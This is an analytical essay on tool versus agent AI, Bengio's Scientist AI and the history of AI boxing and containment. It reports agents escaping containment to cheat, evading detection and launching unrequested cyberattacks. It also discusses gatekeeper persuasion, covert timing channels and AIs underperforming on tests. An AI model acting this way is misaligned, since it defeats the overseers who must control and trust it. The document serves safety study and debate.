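Karnofsky had counted on people being able to inspect a tool's reasoning. But it is hard to see how a system reached its answers, and a reviewer who can't do so is more likely to approve a bad plan. This was a good reason to think tools less safe than he had supposed, though not to think them as dangerous as agents. With a tool, a person can still reject a plan that looks wrong before anything happens, which isn't possible with an agent that acts at once.

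None of these reasons shows whether tools would suffice, because that depends on how much speed and convenience people would give up to keep control, and nobody had measured this. Karnofsky still thought tools had potential, but he saw a greater risk than before that the approach would prove infeasible.

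## How AI agents became the normal product

In the ten years after Karnofsky changed his mind, companies sold both tools and agents, and customers chose between them.

At first the results seemed to favour Karnofsky. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took in text and returned text. It could translate, summarise and write simple programs, but users had to act on its output themselves. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, worked the same way. But there were already signs that this might not last. In a later note to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern admitted having thought the idea that a tool could plan like an agent was mostly theoretical. That changed when GPT-3 turned out to imitate agents well after learning only to predict text.

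In 2023 a forum user set out the predictions of Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Gwern and asked how accurate they had been. One commenter credited Karnofsky with half-foreseeing the boom in text generators, but thought Gwern was winning because people were turning these generators into agents as fast as they could. Another thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because the new systems were far more general than supporters of tools had expected and yet "extremely non-agentic". This commenter had expected so much general ability to require agency.

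A third commenter was sure that agents were coming, and said this would prove badly mistaken if the best systems five years later were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take a long series of actions without people. The one exception was if people had agreed to hold agents back. The five years run until 2028, but companies were selling agents that could take a long series of actions on their own long before then.

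### Turning a text predictor into an agent

Suppose a shop's website sometimes adds tax twice, and the owner wants an AI to fix it. A language model alone can only suggest what might be wrong. To turn it into an agent, a programmer starts by writing a short program that sends the model the owner's request and prompts it for the next step. The program adds the model's answer to a record of the work and sends the whole record back, repeating this loop until an answer indicates that the job is done.

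This can work even with a base model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the text describes someone with a goal, the model continues it with what a person with that goal would probably write.

The programmer then gives the model access to other software. The model still produces only text, but that text can now include commands in an agreed format, such as one to search the website's code for the word "tax". The loop program runs each command, and some of them change files. It then pastes the result into the record.

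An agent also needs a memory, because the model keeps nothing between calls except what is in the record, which eventually becomes too long for it to read. The program therefore lets the model save notes, for example that the code sets the tax rate in two places, and shows it those notes when they are relevant.

A system like this still fails at long jobs, because mistakes add up. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and one failure ruins the job, a 50-step job succeeds only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). At 99.8% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Developers improve these odds with reinforcement learning on long tasks. The model attempts thousands of jobs that a computer can check, such as software repairs that must pass a set of tests, and training strengthens the sequences of steps that succeeded. The model can also learn to notice a failed step and recover from it.

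Karnofsky had said that programmers could separate the calculation of a plan from its execution. He was largely right about language models, since the part that executes the plan is a small program that anyone can remove or add. But this also means that a company that releases a tool can't be sure it will remain a tool. And removing that program from a trained agent doesn't undo its training in getting results, which may still affect its advice.

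### How quickly agents improved

In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for two other leading models. The best agent still fell short on most projects, but about a year earlier it had fallen short on nearly all of them.

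METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 200 times as long, which is between seven and eight doublings. At that rate, horizons would reach a month of work in about four and a half years.

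On that trend, the horizon would have been about six hours by November 2026. By then agents often finished software tasks that would take a person a day or more, so progress was, if anything, faster than the trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that month, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that progress had also become harder to track.

OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without help. The table gives the figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

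| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. In October the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn 2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. But stepping in when an agent goes wrong is different from approving each of its actions in advance, as Karnofsky had imagined people would.

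### What demand and competition contributed

People wanted agents before agents worked well. Within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, hobbyists had put it in loops and given it goals, although OpenAI was selling it as something to talk to. These early agents often got stuck or repeated themselves. Demand already existed, so it can't fully explain why agents became normal later; the technology also had to improve.

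The timing suggests that reinforcement learning contributed a lot to this. Epoch AI found that its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warned separately that the speed-up might not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check. Programming is easy to check and has many paying customers, which helps explain why agents became common there first.

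Once agents worked, people used them heavily. OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, put the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a figure of up to $23,000 for the heaviest users. The median is at list prices, which OpenAI doesn't have to pay, so these figures are better evidence that researchers find agents useful than of what an outside customer would spend.

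It's harder to tell how much competition mattered. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that rivalry between companies and between countries was selecting for more autonomous systems. That is plausible, but even without rivals, companies might have built agents because customers wanted them. The best evidence that competition mattered is that people inside the companies wanted to go more slowly and the companies didn't. In September 2026, as Kahn describes, OpenAI published an account of how agents were speeding up its research. At about the same time its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. Asking everyone to slow down together makes sense if a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

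Accidents did not reverse the trend either. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI shut down a training service on 20 July 2026 after agents compromised its research infrastructure. It kept using agents and still aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks companies should build something other than AI agents. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. According to The Logic, LawZero started with a reported US$30 million from donors and later received a major grant from the Gates Foundation and backing from the Canadian government.

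In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI poses the danger of a rogue agent only if it has intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to affect the world). Scientist AI is supposed to be very intelligent, with no goals and very few affordances. One part generates theories that might explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, which would have searched for the best action and displayed it, Scientist AI doesn't recommend anything unless someone builds a further program around it.

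*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how to keep goals out of an AI called the Predictor. It would learn from data that distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true", instead of imitating what people write, including their lies. Suppose many advertisements call a pill effective and a careful trial finds that it isn't. A network that imitates text may repeat the advertisements, but the Predictor would have to treat them as evidence that companies make such claims, and estimate separately whether the pill works.

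The other safeguard is consequence-invariant training: training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Developers couldn't even choose between two versions by checking which one's forecasts came true after release. This answers Yudkowsky's worry about a program that causes a patient's death by predicting it, because the Predictor would learn only from a fixed set of past data and would not be rewarded for making its own predictions come true.

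The Predictor would also act as a guardrail, checking answers and actions before the system releases them. It would compare the log-odds of harm if the system acts with the log-odds if it does nothing. For a probability *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Suppose the chance of some harm is 0.1% if the system does nothing. An action that raises it to 0.2% increases the log-odds by about 0.7, and one that raises it to 0.5% increases them by about 1.6. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would allow the first action and block the second.

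### How strong is the guarantee?

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues claimed that Scientist AI would become safer as it used more computing power, because its training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computing brings the network closer to it. That guarantee holds only in the limit. The 2026 paper contains a theorem about systems that haven't reached the limit:

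chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If all possible Predictors are sorted into groups that fit the training data about equally well, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, counted before training favours some Predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C were also a billion, the theorem would show only that the chance is at most 100%.

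Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a catastrophe would require the Predictor to underestimate harm in many separate answers that fit together. If a disaster required 20 checks to fail, and each had an independent 10% chance of failing, all 20 would fail once in 10²⁰ attempts. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards dangerous answers, so training could favour a dangerous Predictor only by accident.

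The argument about C is the weaker one, because neural networks reuse what they learn. A single learned bias could lower a Predictor's estimates of harm in every answer, and the 20 failures would then be no less likely than one. The GPT-4o experiment with insecure code showed that narrow training can change behaviour across many unrelated subjects. It isn't a direct counterexample, because its training examples implied ill intent, which Bengio's team wants to prevent the Predictor from absorbing, but it's a good reason to measure C before relying on the theorem. The team also concedes that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in sentences, which would make them hard to inspect.

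LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges other limits to the guarantee. The guarantee covers only the danger that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. The paper also specifies what sorting claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give a finished method for doing it.

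Progress in 2026 was mostly theoretical. In January Bengio told Fortune (2026) he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals, after feeling "desperate" about the problem three years earlier. The formal safety case followed in July. Later that month LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero needed to train and test the main components at scale.

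People have also increasingly presented Scientist AI as a companion to agents. The 2025 proposal already included this use, alongside helping scientists and helping to build smarter AI safely. *AI Safety* (September 2026) describes the Predictor supervising agents within a larger set of controls. If an agent proposed installing a software update, for example, the Predictor would estimate what could go wrong. LawZero is now researching its own agentic extensions.

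### Can a predictor stay a predictor?

A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent with very little code. The Predictor would supply the probabilities for the expected-utility rule, and the user would write the scores. A loop could then carry out the chosen action, add the result to the Predictor's input and query it again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2025 proposal. They would use the guardrail to block dangerous requests, but someone who stole the system or ran their own copy could remove it, so they also call for security measures, laws and treaties.

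An agent built this way would pursue its user's goals rather than hidden goals of its own, which is an improvement. But it would still maximise a score that someone wrote down, so the old problems with the broom and the cauldron would return.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind raise a different objection in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They agree that high intelligence doesn't in theory require agency, but warn that even an oracle whose only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors has a reason to make the world more predictable or to steer users towards easier questions. Consequence-invariant training is a good answer to this if developers keep to it, but they would be tempted not to, because checking forecasts against events is an obvious way to improve a forecaster. The 2026 design allows developers to add later events to the data for a new Predictor, but not to reward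 the old one for its influence on those events.

Like Gwern, Genewein and colleagues expect economic pressure to favour autonomous agents. This pressure is a serious problem for Scientist AI as a replacement for agents, but a smaller one for Scientist AI as a guardrail. In the earlier example of a software repair with 400 steps, human approval of every step added 3 hours and 20 minutes. A Predictor that checked each step in three seconds would add only 20 minutes. Bengio and colleagues think a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so the Predictor would still be expensive to run. A company might pay for it to avoid expensive accidents, or because a regulator required it.

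### Which claims about tools did the market settle?

Karnofsky's claim that tools would come first proved fairly accurate. The first general language models ran as tools, and most of today's agents can still run that way if someone removes the loop and asks only for a plan. Whether tools would come first was the original question, and what companies released is the right evidence for answering it. The best opposing argument, that systems learn better by acting, turned out to matter mainly after training on prediction had already produced general systems. The evidence is limited, though, because Karnofsky meant an AI vastly more intelligent than people, and the tools of 2020 to 2022 were nothing like that. If companies build such an AI by present methods, it will probably have trained as an agent.

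The forecast that tools would suffice failed. The dispute over it ended for good reasons, because whether tools suffice depends on what people are willing to give up, and their choices are direct evidence of that. Karnofsky's best defence was that tools had to suffice only until they had helped researchers design a safe agent. Tools had a few years to do this, but companies released agents without a solution to alignment. However, people chose agents in a market where anyone who preferred one could have it, so their choices don't show that they couldn't manage with tools if governments restricted agents. Similarly, the popularity of leaded petrol didn't show that cars couldn't run without lead.

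Nobody refuted the claim that tools are safer than agents. People mostly stopped discussing it because agents were selling, which has no bearing on whether agents are dangerous. Objections from Yudkowsky, and from Karnofsky after he changed his mind, made tools look less safe, but not as dangerous as agents. Karnofsky's best argument for tools was that a system which doesn't choose its answers for their effects has no reason to deceive anyone. Bengio has now made that argument much more precise, and its critics have mainly replied that people would misuse such a system or wouldn't buy it.

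Agents' behaviour in 2026 gives the claim some support. Bengio's September essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for. A system that only answers questions can't do these things unless a person or another program acts on its answers. But nobody has yet compared these agents with a predictor of similar ability. LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions, and the most useful thing to learn from them would be whether a large Predictor's mistakes about harm are random or tend to occur together.

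## The case for and against keeping an AI in a box

Karnofsky and Bengio hoped to build AI with no goals of its own. Boxing is a precaution in case that hope fails and an AI has goals that would lead it to harm people. A box has three parts:

- *Physical isolation:* the AI runs on computers that have no network connection and control no machinery.
- *Limits on information:* designers restrict what the AI can learn about the outside world and what it can send out, for example to typed answers.
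- *A gatekeeper:* a person reads what comes out, and decides whether to act on it and whether to give the AI more freedom.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom grouped boxing with other ways of limiting what an AI can do, such as running it on inferior hardware or setting tripwires that shut it down automatically. None of these changes the AI's goals. People argued less about isolation than about information and the gatekeeper, because a completely isolated AI is useless.

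### From confinement to the leakproof singularity

Drexler suggested in 1986 that people could confine machines more intelligent than themselves, examine their results and use them safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of subjective time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

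At that ratio, ten years of the prisoner's thinking takes a little over five minutes outside. In that time, a master who types 40 words a minute can send only about 200 words, so the prisoner would have very little new to think about. The masters also own the computer and could run it more slowly. Vinge's better argument was that a superhuman AI might think in better ways as well as faster. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran for a thousand years, and slowing an AI down wouldn't remove that sort of advantage.

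In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers described a stricter box. Developers would create AI inside a simulated world, watch how it behaved, and let it out only if it seemed benign. He called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity", after the singularity, a runaway process in which AIs design ever more intelligent AIs. He argued that nobody could achieve this ideal, because watching the simulation lets information out and running it unwatched would be pointless. Developers would also have to keep information about people out of the simulation, because a superintelligence could use that information to work out how to influence its observers. Language models don't meet that condition, since they learn from human writing.

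Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed. He still recommended simulated worlds for earlier and weaker systems, so that people could study them, slow them down if necessary and release them in stages.

The best-known papers on how to box an AI offered no guarantee that the box would hold. In "Leakproofing the singularity", the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2011) formally defined Chalmers's problem and proposed a more secure way to confine an AI. He claimed only that this might delay the harm while people benefited from the AI. "Thinking inside the box" (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways to control an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

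### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky objected mainly to relying on a human gatekeeper. People kept telling him that they could refuse to release an AI, whatever it said. In 2002 he offered to play the AI in a private text chat, with someone who held this view as the gatekeeper. They would talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper hadn't agreed to release him by the end.

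Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 in July. Both gatekeepers let him out. In a 2008 essay he described three more games, which he played after people offered to bet thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped.

The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules afterwards, although he says he had already followed the ones that restrict the AI player. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but can resist by any means, including refusing to be convinced. Some of the rules favour the AI player. The gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI and can't consult friends during the game. If the gatekeeper runs a test on the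 imaginary AI, the AI player decides the result.

The games were a reasonable way to challenge the claim that no one could be talked into opening the box. A single genuine release counts against that claim, and if a person can talk their way out, a much cleverer AI presumably could too. Yudkowsky's two losses are much weaker evidence that a box would contain an AI, since an AI might succeed where he failed.

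It's hard to know whether the gatekeepers gave in for reasons that would matter with a real AI, because neither player may reveal anything except the outcome. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent readers from looking at a transcript and deciding that they would never have given in. That is a real danger, but a trusted third party could have read the conversations and reported on the gatekeepers' reasons without publishing the transcripts. Hal Finney, a reader of Yudkowsky's page, suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, to show how firm the gatekeeper's resolve was.

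The gatekeepers were also self-selected. Yudkowsky said he would play only people who advocated boxing and couldn't imagine being persuaded. In his 2008 account, the people who offered larger bets seemed merely curious. Neither group resembles trained guards. Even if the five had been a random sample of possible guards, three releases would be consistent with a true release rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A gatekeeper who gave in endangered no one and, in the early games, lost a few dollars. A real guard, however, might have to resist for months against something more capable than Yudkowsky.

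Yampolskiy called the experiments unscientific and said that Yudkowsky had designed them to show that confinement was impossible. The first complaint is fair, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The second goes too far, since a gatekeeper could win by saying no for two hours, and two gatekeepers did win. The experiments are a reason not to rely on one person's resolve, but they don't test a box that restricts what the AI can say.

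### How much can twenty answers carry?

James Babcock, who has studied AI containment, described the strictest policy in slides for a talk. Under this policy, people ask the AI a few multiple-choice questions, so that its output has no room for hidden messages. He listed this among the "expensive" strategies.

Each yes-or-no answer doubles the number of possible messages an AI can send, so *n* answers allow 2ⁿ messages, and twenty allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A page of 2,000 characters, each chosen from 32 letters and punctuation marks, allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 3,000 digits. The great attraction of a narrow channel is that its limit holds however intelligent the AI is and doesn't depend on the gatekeeper being clever or strong-willed.

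Narrowing the channel also makes the AI less useful. Suppose chemists have a numbered list of 1,048,576 compounds, exactly one of which cures a disease, and testing each one costs $100. They can ask the AI whether the cure is in the first half of the list, then whether it is in the first half of what remains, and so on.

| Answers allowed | Distinct messages | Compounds left to test | Cost of testing them all |
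|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,048,576 | about $105 million |
| 5 | 32 | 32,768 | about $3.3 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | about $102,000 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 32 | $3,200 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 | $100 |

Each answer the chemists do without halves the number of messages the AI could send and doubles the number of compounds they have to test. With all twenty answers, they need to test only one compound, but a hostile AI could direct them to any compound on the list, including the most poisonous. With ten answers, it could direct them only to a group of 1,024.

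Twenty yes-or-no answers are very useful here because people have already written the list and can easily check the result. They would be almost useless for designing something new. Yudkowsky had worried that a planner might recommend a DNA sequence that nobody could check. Each position in a sequence holds one of four bases, so spelling out 1,000 bases takes 2,000 yes-or-no answers. Limiting the AI to twenty answers therefore prevents it from spelling out either a dangerous sequence or a cure of that length.

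The limit has to cover everything the AI ever sends, because at twenty answers a day it would send 2,000 in only 100 days. Designers would also have to count signals they didn't intend. Computer security researchers had recognised since the 1970s that a program can pass on information through, for example, the size of the bill for running it. If an observer can tell which of eight moments an AI chose for each answer, the timing adds three bits to each answer (2³ = 8), so twenty answers carry 80 bits instead of 20. Releasing every answer at a fixed time would remove that channel.

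Limiting an AI to a few messages doesn't guarantee that it will do little harm, either. A single false "yes" could be disastrous if the AI is asked whether a reactor is safe to start. This limit works best when people can test an answer before they rely on it, but much of what people want from a superintelligence is advice they can't test.

### The argument from computability

Some researchers tried to settle the matter with mathematics. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argued that no algorithm could contain a superintelligence with complete reliability. The paper received a lot of press attention.

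The argument starts from Alan Turing's result about the **halting problem**, which is to predict whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved that no method can do this correctly for every program. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts, making the prediction wrong.

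Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about safety:

1. Suppose there is a checker, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running program R on data D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I without affecting the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful step. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets there.
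4. The checker's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops.
5. Since no method can reveal that for every T and I, the checker can't exist.

Nothing in these steps requires intelligence. T could be any ordinary program that might get stuck in a loop. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument to superintelligence by assuming that such an AI could run any program, could receive any data as input, and has at least one way to harm people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

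The proof is correct, but its significance depends on how the paper defines containment. Under that definition, people can contain an AI only if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm *and* lets it act otherwise. A box that never opens doesn't qualify, because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem therefore shows that nobody can build a lock that opens in exactly the cases where opening it is safe, not that an AI can get out of a locked box. It is no objection to following Yampolskiy's advice, which the paper quotes, that an AI should never leave its box "regardless of circumstances".

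The paper's wording also became more cautious. An early version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), called "such containment" impossible in principle. The 2021 text calls "total containment" impossible and adds that approximate checkers might work with an arbitrarily small rate of error. That is a large concession, but a checker that is wrong about one program in a billion could still be wrong about the one it is checking, especially if a hostile AI wrote that program to fool it.

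### What the theorem leaves possible

A checker can be useful without being right about every program. It could approve only programs it can prove safe and refuse the rest, and no theorem rules this out. Suppose 950 of 1,000 programs are harmless, and the checker approves 600 of those and refuses the other 400 programs. It has approved nothing harmful, but people have to do without 350 harmless programs. A checker that refuses everything is perfectly safe and easy to write, and the difficulty is making one that approves enough programs to be useful.

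Mathematicians already use programs of this kind on the halting problem. *Turing machines deciders, part I*, by Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025), describes programs that examine a simple computer called a Turing machine and report "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". Each program recognises a particular kind of endless behaviour, so one may get an answer for a machine that another reports as unknown.

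Other programs of the same type helped solve a problem that Alfonseca and colleagues had used to show how hard prediction is. The problem is to find the longest time that a Turing machine with a given number of internal states can run on a blank tape before it stops. In 2021 they noted that nobody knew the answer for five states, because about 40 machines remained unresolved. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that the answer is 47,176,870 steps. They established whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Their automatic methods dealt with all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop. The proof-checking program Coq verified the whole result.

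The success also suggests how far such methods are from checking an AI. A five-state machine has at most ten rules, yet the final project took two years and involved hundreds of people. The same researchers think the behaviour of some six-state machines depends on hard, unsolved mathematics. Other researchers have built a 748-state machine whose behaviour the standard axioms of set theory can't settle, if those axioms are consistent. An AI with billions of weights is far larger, and developers don't choose its weights to make proofs easy.

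Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) argued in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that designers could choose to build a different kind of system. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers have proved that a particular operating system works as its designers specified, although no method can do this for all software. CSER also rejected the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run every possible program. Designers could build one that can't, because the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary.

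Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They said that formal proofs work only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence would have to be much more general to help with epidemics or poverty. This claim about engineering may well be right, but it doesn't follow from their theorem.

Operators can also avoid the halting problem by setting a time limit. If HaltHarm shuts down after a million steps, a checker can run T for a million steps and see whether it stops. This may take a lot of computation, but it is possible in principle. That leaves the much harder task of predicting how an AI's actions would affect the world and deciding which effects count as harm. Alfonseca and colleagues set that task aside by supposing that someone had already written perfect control strategies. CSER admitted that complex programs can still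 have unintended consequences that nobody predicts in practice. These practical problems are better reasons than the theorem to doubt that a box would work.

### One layer among several

Most defenders of boxing wanted to combine it with other precautions. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) pointed out that careful developers would want to test a general AI before using it. The tests could be dangerous if the AI was as intelligent as its testers, so the developers would need somewhere safe to run them. On this view, a box only has to hold an AI long enough for people to find out what they have built.

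Turchin (2021) modelled an ideal box on nuclear power stations, which have several levels of defence in case one fails. Developers would limit the AI's abilities, design it to fail safely and add further barriers around it. He thought boxing was a poor solution by itself but could stop some treacherous AIs as an additional measure.

The comparison with power stations is useful, but layers of protection are much weaker if one cause can defeat them all. Suppose there are three layers, each with a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, all three will fail one time in 1,000. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that the AI is clever enough to defeat all of them. The chance of total failure rises to about 1.1%, or eleven times as much, and adding a fourth layer of the same kind would hardly reduce it. In 2011 a single tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators at the Fukushima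 Daiichi power station. Unlike a tsunami, a hostile AI might also look for weaknesses.

Layers therefore help most against accidents and against AIs that aren't much more capable than the people who built the defences. Turchin thought a good box might hold an AI of about human level, but not a superintelligence. His critics would have accepted much of this. In the dialogue that introduces Yudkowsky's experiment, the sceptic says a box might work for an AI less intelligent than people. Vinge and Yudkowsky were arguing about AIs far more intelligent than people, while those who defended boxing mostly hoped to study the systems that would come before them.

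The two sides mainly disagreed about how long AIs would stay useful but still containable. A box helps much more if people have years to test such systems than if they have a few days. Language models have given people several years, so the defenders of boxing were right that there would be something to test. But the gatekeeper still has to decide when a system has become too capable for the box, and a test inside the box may not reveal that if the AI has a reason to do badly on it.

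## How boxing was given up in products and partly returned

In 2021, while researchers were still publishing papers on whether anyone could contain a superintelligence, OpenAI connected a language model to the live web. Over the next five years, companies gave their models more and more access. Developers and their customers wanted the models connected, so no AI had to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out.

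### How the models got connected

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) was an early step away from boxing. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. At each turn the model read a short description of the current page and issued one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or saving a quotation. When it had enough material, it wrote an answer with references. People preferred the best version's answers to those of humans using the same browser 56% of the time. The references also let people check an answer without researching the subject themselves, so web access was useful for alignment research as well as for products.

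In a short section on risks, Nakano and colleagues wrote that if the model could fill in web forms, it might edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior. They judged the risk from such side effects "very low", because the model could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, and seemed far too weak to get round those limits. They cited *Crystal Society*, a science-fiction novel, for the idea that a more capable system might get round them. They thought developers should have to produce stronger evidence of safety before connecting more capable models to the web, "even at train time".

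Earlier advocates of boxing would hardly have called WebGPT's setup a box. A search of 50 characters, each chosen from 32, can carry any of 2²⁵⁰ messages, compared with 2²⁰ for twenty yes-or-no answers. The model was also online during training, whereas Chalmers had wanted people to study an AI in isolation before letting it out. The argument for WebGPT was still good, because a search engine does very little with an odd query, so it hardly matters how much information the query could carry. It does matter when whatever receives the message can act on it.

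OpenAI took that step on 23 March 2023, when it launched plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other software. In the launch post, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the company explained that a language model could learn only from its training data and could produce only text, and that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out. Different plugins had different limits:

| Plugin | What ChatGPT could do with it | Main limit |
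|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Search and read current web pages | It couldn't submit forms |
| Code interpreter | Run programs it had written | The programs had no internet access |
| Retrieval | Search someone's files, notes or emails | Developers chose what to include |
| Other companies' services | Order food or book a flight | Each service offered a fixed set of actions |

OpenAI's testers had found that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions. The company said it was using these findings to restrict risky behaviour, and it gave people access gradually to study the effects. Cutting the code interpreter off from the internet made it less useful, but OpenAI called this "the right initial tradeoff".

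The next day an AI safety researcher who posts as davidad (2023) pointed out that OpenAI was being inconsistent. It had kept the model's code offline for safety, but it had also partnered with Zapier, a company that links other firms' software, to let the model take more than 50,000 actions in 5,000 apps. With 50,000 actions, there are 2.5 billion possible sequences of two, far too many to test one by one. This weakens the possible defense that a fixed list of actions is safer than arbitrary code.

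By 2025, AI systems had more access. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported that most people still used AI only through chat, but that agents were increasingly using email and coding tools on users' behalf, with access to large amounts of information on the users' computers. An agent that books travel or answers messages has to submit forms and send replies, so the limits on WebGPT's browser would make it useless.

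Companies therefore needed a different case for safety. In 2021, OpenAI had relied mostly on limits to what WebGPT could reach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 instead described tests of how the models behaved when they operated a computer or wrote code, and included the company's first detailed alignment assessment. In its *2025 pilot risk report*, Anthropic argued that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. These assessments were much fuller than the three paragraphs on WebGPT, as Nakano and colleagues had said they should be for more capable models. But Anthropic's models were also much less confined, so confinement would offer much less protection if the company had misjudged them.

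### Did anyone argue that connection was safe?

People mostly said that connecting AI models to outside systems was useful. In a launch-day note also called *ChatGPT plugins*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that plugins made ChatGPT much more interesting as a general-purpose tool, and did not mention safety. OpenAI argued that its own connections were safe enough, given the limits on them. It didn't argue that connecting a superintelligence would be safe, and Nakano and colleagues cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the view that it would be unsafe.

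Someone replied to davidad with a much broader argument. They wrote that the model "is not an agent and has no goals", so giving it real-world controls might make it dangerous in the way a self-driving car is, but a model of this type would never take over the world. This is close to Karnofsky's case for tools. Another message in the thread pointed out that a model without goals can still simulate characters that have them. This second argument was better, because programmers were already putting models in loops that turn such simulations into agents.

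Not all safety researchers thought connecting models to the internet was a mistake. The Center for AI Safety warned in its *AI Safety Newsletter #1* that plugins brought "a new set of risks". But Nakano and colleagues thank the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, later the founder of METR, for suggesting WebGPT. Most defenders of boxing had been thinking of an AI as clever as its testers, so they could decide that GPT-3 didn't need a box, and accept WebGPT, without changing their minds.

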